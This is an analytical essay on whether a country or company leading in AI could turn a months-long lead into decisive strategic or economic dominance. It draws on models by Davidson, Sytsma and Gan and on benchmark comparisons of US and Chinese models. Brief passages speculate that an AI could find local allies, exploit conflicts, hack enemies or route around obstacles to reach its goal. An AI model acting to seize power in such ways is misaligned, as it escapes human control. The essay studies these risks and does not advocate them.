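A speed-up can be far too small to count as an explosion and still be large enough to reopen the chance for decisive action. Davidson and Houlden cite five researchers who estimated, on average, that overall AI progress would be five times faster once AI can do all the research. When the researchers estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the answers came to 14-fold, so these guesses are not very stable. If the pace stayed constant at fivefold, there would be no singularity, but one year would bring five years of ordinary progress, equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute.

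The invented example in the first section assumed a three-month lag and a required margin of ten months' ordinary progress. In that example, a tenfold speed-up lasting six months opened a window of a bit more than seven months. A fivefold speed-up of the same length would still open one for five and a half months. With a threefold speed-up, the margin would peak at nine months' ordinary progress, so the window would never open.

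The limit that Erdil and Barnett expect might not stop the window from reopening either. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast, but only for one year's worth of gains at the old pace, the burst would last less than six weeks. The leader's margin would still be above ten for about two and a half months, until the follower had its own burst.

A speed-up that lasts long enough opens the window if it exceeds the required margin divided by the follower's lag, a ratio of about 3.3 in this example. Even a tenfold speed-up would not open it if the lag were one month, but a twofold speed-up would if the lag were six months.

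## The view that dominance would come through economic growth, not one act

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without a weapon or a sudden breakthrough, if its economy grew faster than all the others for so long that it ended up producing nearly everything. Its government might never attack anyone or break an international rule. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

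### How the larger economy pulls away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. American output is about eight times British output, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson thinks AI that could do all human work, physical as well as mental, would change this. Today's economies can't manufacture workers. With such AI, a country could turn its output into robots and chips, which would supply more labor and so produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

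Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate at any time is k times current output, so a larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose one country starts with 1.5 times the output of another, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If k is 0.02, the larger country starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the smaller one at 2 percent.

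| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 33 | 150 | 2.9 | 51 |

The smaller country is always about 17 years behind, but the economic gap those years represent widens as growth accelerates. The same is true of a fixed lag between two laboratories.

The formula makes the larger country's output infinite soon after year 33, which is impossible, but the argument doesn't depend on infinite output. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives a more modest version. At 3 percent growth, a country that is 50 percent larger is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years and the country is still 14 years ahead, its lead amounts to seven doublings, so it produces 128 times as much as the other country, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

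Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. Such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Reaching that pace would take longer, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double for the first time.

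Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so growth is very fast but doesn't keep accelerating. A country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, and the ratio would stay at four. That would be a huge advantage in a war, but the country would still be far from producing 99 percent of world output. For one country to outgrow the rest in Davidson's sense, new technology must keep shortening the doubling time. Binder thinks this would probably happen, since AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

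### Trade and self-sufficiency

One of four objections Davidson raises to his own argument is that countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

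He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total. China would produce two-thirds if its output alone rose eightfold.

The British example only weakly supports this. Only a country with less than an eighth of world output can multiply its share by eight, and Britain never came close to producing half. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

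Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reinvent the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML before it could produce the most advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have that share, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

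This works only if the losses are about equal. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and the others have 40. If the break cuts the leader's output to a third and everyone else's to a half, each side ends up with 20 percent of the original total and the leader's advantage is gone. The leader would need to know beforehand which side depended more on the other, and supply chains are complicated enough that it could easily guess wrong.

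### Diffusion

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A leader in AI has to make each discovery, while others can learn from what it publishes and sells. (Whether secrecy or security could prevent this is a separate question.)

The leader's companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology abroad. AI would supply an enormous amount of mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and physical labor. Most of these are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. If several American companies compete for the business, the Germans may keep most of the profit. Whoever keeps the profit, the robots would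 be in Germany and could be used to build more robots there.

To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer. A ban would make the world poorer, and would have to exclude friendly democracies if the aim was for the United States to dominate alone. Davidson doubts that the country is coordinated enough to do it, or that its people would want to. He sees two ways it could happen. A small group might seize power with the help of obedient AI and then block the trade. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same to the United States and its allies.

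In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo applied his earlier point about spying to copying foreign products, which takes people months or years. He argued that if the leader's technology were advancing 100 times as fast as today, the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. He saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor.

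Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that one country had superintelligence and nobody else would have it for months. Davidson assumed that Europeans could use American AI, or Chinese AI that was somewhat worse. He conceded that in a software explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month gap would amount to about a millionfold difference in effective compute, and that Germany might well be unable to catch up using the worse AI. But he expected the gap to close once the software explosion reached its limits. Followers could then catch up if industry still had years of rapid growth ahead.

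Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thought that by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader might already own more than half of the world's useful physical capital and could cut everyone else off. Davidson agreed that this would be enough for dominance, but doubted that factories and robots could double in under three months so soon after the software explosion. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, a six-month lead gives the leader only about 40 percent more output than it would have had without the lead. For a lead in AI to produce economic dominance, industry would have to grow several times faster than that, or the lead would have to last for years.

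Existing companies could also hold out for a share of the gains. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it or pay its suppliers to switch sides.

### Would a winning bloc split again?

Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc.

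He thinks this is probably not enough to stop a bloc, because its members might take the risk or use AI to make binding promises to one another. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest, but only if it accepted some short-term losses and made a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

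A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start much further behind. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion and had nine months before it lost its monopoly on the best AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take about nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. Davidson originally thought such rapid growth unlikely, but later added that it was more plausible if a software explosion came first.

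Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might be caught once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system would make its temporary lead permanent.

### When gaps close and when they widen

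Davidson argues mostly in words. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when a temporary lead in AI fades and when it grows. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which the leader's advantages reinforce one another so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. A leader can have this advantage without intending to or using it to coerce anyone.

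The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware. Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap, both measured as logarithms, so that zero means the blocs are equal. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, a simplified notation for the model is

dx/dt = a·x + b·z

dz/dt = c·x − d·z.

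Here b is how strongly wide use improves the technology, for example by producing training data, and c is how strongly improvements in the technology widen its use. The rate at which the follower catches up in deployment is d. The most important number is a, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if copying tends to close the gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy.

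If a is positive, the gaps always widen. If a is negative, they close only when |a|·d is greater than b·c. Suppose a is −0.2 and d is 0.2, so |a|·d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b·c is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, b·c is 0.09 and the lead grows. A leader can therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion if using AI improves it quickly enough.

The leader can keep pulling ahead of the follower even when chips are scarce. A shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can spend its higher income on more chips. These allow wider use, which improves the technology and raises income again. Let m be how strongly an income gap feeds hardware investment, and e how quickly the hardware gap would otherwise close. If a is negative, the gap widens when b·m is greater than |a|(e − m). In both cases, slow investment in other capital mostly delays the divergence.

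### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and letting investment adjust quickly or slowly. The ranges below cover all eight combinations.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gaps close over time | 20–24% |
| Gaps widen, but income gap is below 100-fold after 20 years | 16–38% |
| Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years | 39–62% |

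The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years. In the middle group, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years, which hardly counts as dominance. A longer head start had little effect on how often the gaps closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month head start.

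AI progress was self-reinforcing (a was positive) in 96 percent of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Those runs took about ten years on average. Sytsma adds in a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that some took only three years and that the median without self-reinforcement was 14.5 years. Nearly all of the 82 runs without self-reinforcement relied on reinvestment in hardware, and only two relied on deployment alone.

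These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on how Sytsma chose a. Each run drew a at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so more than 60 percent of runs assumed self-reinforcement from the start. That implies about 2,500 such runs, and 1,942 of them, or about 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. About 5 percent of the other runs did. If you gave self-reinforcement a one-in-five chance and accepted everything else in the model, you would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20 percent, compared with the 51 percent of all runs that reached one.

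The top of the range for a is also doubtful. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after copying. This gives the leader's technology an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies the existing gap by 0.5, so the extra growth increases as the leader pulls ahead. If the leader's technology starts out 2.7 times as good as the follower's, after four years it would be 20 times as good with a constant advantage of 0.5, but about 1,600 times as good with the model's feedback, even before including deployment.

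Sytsma also leaves out trade in goods, alliances and the possibility that people lose control of the AI, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labor. In the model, catching up gets no easier as the gap grows, although in practice a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, a runaway gap could level off at a large but finite size. The model's conditions for gaps to close or widen are therefore more useful than its shares or dates.

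### What the follower could do

Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and tested what would have happened if the follower had acted when the leader was five times as rich. In the "denial" strategy, the follower restricts the leader's chip supply and ability to expand. In the "containment" strategy, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each strategy kept the gap below 100-fold for the full 20 years.

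| Follower's strategy | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

With self-reinforcing progress, even strong denial usually only delayed the 100-fold gap by a little over a year. It worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower started early. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Without self-reinforcement, however, forceful action made a great difference even at a fivefold gap.

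It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chips. The follower would need to control something the leader couldn't quickly replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML. A follower that still had such a supplier would be in a much better position than one would expect from its income, and would be wise to use that control before the leader found a substitute.

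### A long window

On this view, the leader's margin grows over years and no single moment decides the outcome. The leader would need to keep investing and restrict what its companies sell abroad throughout. The country with the best AI might not win. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

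Nothing like this shows up in growth figures yet. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025. The fund's managing director, Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add around half a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade.

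Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is the nearest thing to Davidson's bloc. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, reports that Pax Silica's members have grown 2.5 percent a year since late 2022, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7 group of rich countries. At those rates, the bloc would take about 50 years to double in size relative to the G7. The United States and Japan belong to both groups, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI's effect on growth.

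If growth did take off, rivals would have the most time to respond while the gap still looked modest. Suppose the two-country example ran ten times as fast, with the larger country initially growing at 30 percent a year. Its output would be 2.25 times the smaller country's after two years, six times after three, and more than 50 times a few months later. In the first two years, other governments could still restrict supplies, tax foreign-owned factories or form a larger bloc of their own. If they waited for an obvious gap, they would have very little time left.

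Other countries could also attack the leader. When Kokotajlo claimed that even a small country could outgrow the world, he assumed that nobody would go to war with it or impose an embargo. He added that the country would eventually have to use its economic advantage to take control of territory, or of resources in space, or the rest of the world would catch up. Economic growth might then only postpone the decisive act, though the leader would by then be much better able to carry it out.

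## How much a lead of a few months is worth when progress speeds up

When the leader speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose again that the follower repeats everything the leader does, L months later. The gap between them is then the progress the leader has made in the last L months.

AI software improves by multiplication, so it helps to count doublings of efficiency. If the leader's software doubles every d months, then

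gap in doublings = L/d,

and the leader's software is 2^(L/d) times as efficient as the follower's.

If a speed-up shortens d, the gap between the leader and the rival takes L months to reach its new size, because until then part of the gap consists of progress the leader made at the slower pace. If the fast period ends before L months have passed, the gap never gets that large. Ord remarks that self-improving AI would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, which follows from this arithmetic.

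### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before the speed-up, the efficiency of the leader's software doubles every six months. Then AI takes over the research, and efficiency doubles every month for a year and then stops increasing. The follower's software improves in exactly the same way, six months later. In the table, 1 is the leader's efficiency when the speed-up begins.

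| Months since the speed-up began | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 | 11-fold |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64-fold |
| 9 | 512 | 8 | 64-fold |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64-fold |
| 15 | 4,096 | 512 | 8-fold |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | None |

Suppose decisive action requires a 16-fold gap, which is four doublings. For the first six months, the leader gains a doubling every month and the follower gains a sixth of one, so after t months the gap is 1 + 5t/6 doublings. It reaches four at about month 3.6, more than two months before the follower speeds up. After month 12, the follower closes one doubling a month, and the gap falls back to four at month 14. The leader can therefore act decisively for a little over ten months.

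If the follower is only two months behind, the gap starts at about 1.3-fold, reaches 4-fold at month 2, stays there until month 12 and is gone by month 14. No window opens, even though the leader progresses exactly as before.

The threshold is a lag of four months, or four of the new doubling times. The gap stays at its peak until the leader stops, so a lag slightly longer than four months opens a window of about eight months, and a slightly shorter one opens none. No real threshold is this sharp, but a few weeks' difference in the lag could still decide whether a window opens.

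### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that the follower speeds up as much as the leader did, but a follower with fewer chips probably wouldn't. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. At that rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips would need two months for each doubling after reaching the threshold, and the gap would keep growing until the leader stopped. With a six-month lag, the gap would reach 512-fold at month 12, and the window would last until month 22. Even with a two-month lag, the gap would reach 128-fold, and a window would open at month 6 and last until month 18.

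Suppose copying steadily cuts the follower's lag from six months to three over the first six months. The gap just reaches 16-fold at month 4, then falls to 8-fold. If the follower instead steals the leader's latest software at month 6, the window lasts less than two and a half months.

Ordinary leaks may help the follower less when progress speeds up if they still happen at a human pace, as Kokotajlo argued in a comment on a Forethought essay. If an idea takes four months to leak, a follower relying on leaks would be behind by a factor of about 1.6 at the old pace of progress and by a factor of 16 at the new one.

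Copying also helps less as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. In a simplified version of Gan's model, the follower closes a fixed amount, a, of the gap each month through its own research, and a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains through copying. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower draws level after

(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a) months.

Suppose the leader stops at month 12, when four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying. The follower then needs about 12 months to catch up, instead of six. But most of the delay comes at the end, and the gap falls below 16-fold only about ten days later than in the original example. A leader could stay ahead for a year and still lose its chance for decisive action in the first few months.

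If the leader stops improving after three months instead of 12, the gap peaks at 11-fold and no window opens. Once the fast period is long enough to open the window, each extra month of fast progress keeps it open a month longer. Extending the fast period beyond six months doesn't make the gap any larger.

The leader in the example improves its software about 4,000-fold before it stops. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought allows for at least a millionfold improvement, which would take 20 months at one doubling a month. The window would then last until month 22.

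Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of neural networks, silicon chips, available training data and intelligence itself. A follower using the same methods would probably hit the same ceiling as the leader, only later. But a leader that found a way past it could begin a second burst of progress while the follower was still finishing its first.

The gap would be larger if progress kept accelerating. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the last, which would raise the gap at month 6 from 64-fold to about 90-fold. If each doubling took 90 percent as long as the last, and the leader still stopped at 4,096, the gap would peak at about 1,800-fold. But the leader would reach that ceiling in month 7, so the window would close more than two months earlier than in the original example. At the same 90 percent rate, a two-month lag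 would open a window of about six weeks.

| Change to the example | Peak gap, six-month lag | Window, in months | Peak gap, two-month lag | Window, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64-fold | 3.6 to 14 | 4-fold | None |
| Follower has a quarter of the chips | 512-fold | 3.6 to 22 | 128-fold | 6 to 18 |
| Lag halves in six months | 16-fold | None | 3-fold | None |
| Leader stops after three months | 11-fold | None | 4-fold | None |
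| Each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last | 1,800-fold | 3.1 to 11.7 | 34-fold | 6.2 to 7.7 |

Of these four changes, the difference in chips matters most. If both sides progress equally fast, the gap cannot exceed the progress the leader made during the lag. But if the follower is slower, the gap grows for as long as the leader keeps improving, so even a follower that starts close behind can end up far behind. Theft only partly solves this. If a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips stole everything at month 6, it would be 8-fold behind again by month 12.

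The fast doubling time matters even more than any of these, because it is in the exponent. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation would make this 2 to 32 times faster. With a six-month lag, a twofold speed-up would produce a 16-fold gap. Their median estimate, an eightfold speed-up, would produce a gap of about 65,000-fold if it lasted six months. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to calculate what a lead of a few months will be worth.

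### What a 64-fold gap means

The same gap can look large or small depending on how we measure it. In the example, the follower stays six months behind throughout the leader's first year of fast progress. If the leader stopped at any point in that year, the follower would need six months to catch up. Measured as a ratio, though, the gap grows from 2-fold to 64-fold over the same period.

Six doublings of software, or a 64-fold gap, would have taken three years at the old pace. At Forethought's figure of tenfold a year for software and chips combined, that gap equals only about 1.8 years of overall progress. So the same lead can be described as six months, three years or 1.8 years.

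The time a follower needs to catch up can shrink even while the gap stays the same. In Gan's main scenario, if both sides pause, the follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips.

None of these measures shows what the AI can do. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a rough conversion for AI that already matches top human experts. Each tenfold gain in effective compute might give three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within a profession. On these figures, a 64-fold gap would give the leader about seven times as many AI workers as the follower, each 1.5 times as fast and about two standard deviations better. In a profession of two million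 people, that difference in quality is roughly the gap between the 50,000th best and the 60th best.

The estimate of quality comes partly from exam results. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Redwood Research attaches "huge error bars" to the figure, and exams are a poor guide to how much better an AI would be at planning a war.

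Ord points out that the choice of scale can make the same progress look exponential or steady. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. A lead of about 720 Elo points corresponds to 64-to-1 odds of winning. The same is true of reliability. An AI that fails once in 1,000 tasks goes ten times as long between failures as one that fails once in 100, but it succeeds only 0.9 percentage points more often. Whether this difference matters depends on the task, but it could be crucial in a long secret operation that a single mistake would expose.

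Greater ability may also bring little extra power. Progress on some problems is limited by physical experiments, factories or other people's decisions, so even an AI far better than any human might not solve them much faster. But as Redwood Research notes, an AI that is blocked in one area may find another way to reach its goal.

### Nobody knows the threshold

The 16-fold threshold in the example is arbitrary. Each doubling of the threshold shortens the original ten-month window by about two months. The window would last almost 15 months at 4-fold and six months at 64-fold, and above 64-fold it would never open. Being wrong about the threshold by a factor of two might therefore change the window's length by only a couple of months, or it might mean that there is no window at all.

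Estimates of the threshold depend partly on the leader's initial size. Christiano noted in the discussion led by Grace that even if a billion-dollar team became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. By the same arithmetic, a country with a quarter of world output would overtake everyone else combined if its productivity slightly more than tripled and nobody else's improved. But software efficiency is only one part of productivity, so a 64-fold gap in software would not make a country 64 times as productive.

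An actor that outproduced the rest of the world could presumably win by brute force, but a much smaller advantage might be enough. Another participant in the same discussion gave the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that disease had killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could also find local allies and exploit existing conflicts. If so, the advantage an actor needs depends on how divided everyone else is as well as on how advanced their technology is.

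Aschenbrenner uses a more modern example, the Gulf War. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades can let one side win battles with few losses. It is less useful for estimating how much AI progress would produce such a lead. The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a leader in AI would first have to design and manufacture them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too, and that a few months might be decisive if progress were very fast,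 but he does not calculate either figure. He suggests that the first superintelligences might win by hacking, which would avoid the manufacturing delay, at least if it disabled enough of the enemy's forces.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that a single step in AI capability may never be decisive if military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. The leader might then need to be several steps ahead for long enough to build them.

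Whether a given ratio is decisive could also depend on how capable the AI is. Redwood Research considers AI with a million times as much effective compute as the first AI to automate all AI research. It gives about a 50 percent chance that such AI could, within a year, develop technology as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing. If the fast period in the example lasted long enough, the leader would have AI of this kind at month 20 and the follower would have it at month 26. The gap would be 64-fold throughout, but the leader might be unable to do anything decisive with it before month 20. After that, a six-month head start on a new kind of weapon could matter a great deal.

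Gan varies the amount of progress needed for a decisive lead to see how much it matters. In one version of the model, two equal powers agree to pause, and either could cheat by secretly restarting its research. If six months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, no agreement could work, because catching a cheater in time would require more than either side would accept. If a decisive lead took nine months of progress, an agreement could hold for about six months, and if it took 18, for nearly two years.

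A temporary lead might not be decisive. In Gan's main scenario, a weaker follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and overtakes the leader. The leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, because it has far more computing power. The follower would gain nothing lasting by cheating unless it used its lead before then.

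## Whether a leader could keep its lead from being copied or stolen

A leader can use a late speed-up only if its followers stay far enough behind while it lasts. They are not far behind now, and they have several ways to catch up without repeating the leader's work.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading American companies are a few months apart. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Epoch AI says the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the others were two to four months behind OpenAI. However, the margin of error on each score is larger than the gaps between them, and the index leaves out unreleased models.

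*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it had even a 5 percent chance of being the better one. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The lag therefore ranges from four to seven months, depending on how it is measured. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

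Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Using a method from school testing, CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It chose its tests before seeing the results, but the size of the gap still depended heavily on the test.

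| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on familiar kinds of public tests. The mathematics and science tests are also now too easy to show much difference between the best models.

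The same thing happened in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months.

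But a week after the release, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was much worse than the best American models at hacking. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to use a flaw to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so with 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

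Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap between open and closed models with a single number, because that hides which abilities the models have. For decisive action, hacking probably matters more than building websites. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. I would therefore assume a lag of four to eight months between the United States and China, and two to four months between the top American companies.

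Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models keep closing the gap within months. He thinks its future depends on whether companies improve at protecting their models faster than others improve at replicating them.

### What followers can copy without breaking in

In *distillation*, a developer asks a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, because it sells the models being copied and would profit from tougher rules. But the paper also cites Chinese sources, including a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who said that distillation lets laboratories avoid investing in their own training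 data.

A follower can distill only what the leader's model outputs. *The Decoder* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves fewer such answers to learn from. OpenAI also hides most of the reasoning its models do before they answer, so that competitors can't train on it.

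Published methods spread even more easily, and sometimes rivals can reproduce a capability after seeing only that it is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it trained them. By January 2025, DeepSeek had a rival model, R1, and it published its method. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have had more help than the demonstration alone. American and Chinese laboratories may both be becoming less open. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories, which used to release their best models for anyone to download, now seem to be keeping them private.

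Researchers also take what they know to new employers. After a disappointing model in 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and staffed it partly with people hired from its rivals. Within a year it had released Muse Spark, which scored less than three points behind the leader at the time on Epoch's index. Meta also had an enormous number of chips, so hiring doesn't fully explain its recovery, but a company with money and chips can evidently get back to within a few months of the leader quickly.

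Evidence about researchers who carry secrets between countries is harder to find. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. This is weak evidence about secrets, but it means more of the world's researchers are available to America's competitors.

### Stolen models

A follower that steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model at once, including abilities that the leader hides from customers. The follower still needs chips to run the model, and it doesn't automatically learn how the leader trained it.

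AI is making such a theft harder in some ways and easier in others. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could create working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A leader with better AI can find its own weaknesses first, but this protects it only if it installs the fixes before a follower's AI works out which weaknesses they fix.

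### Using the leader's AI to overtake it

Parker Whitfill has argued that automated research could make a lead less secure. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would be ahead of OpenAI and would have spent far less, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill was answering people who expect self-improving AI to secure America's lead over China, and asked how OpenAI would legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping its competitors.

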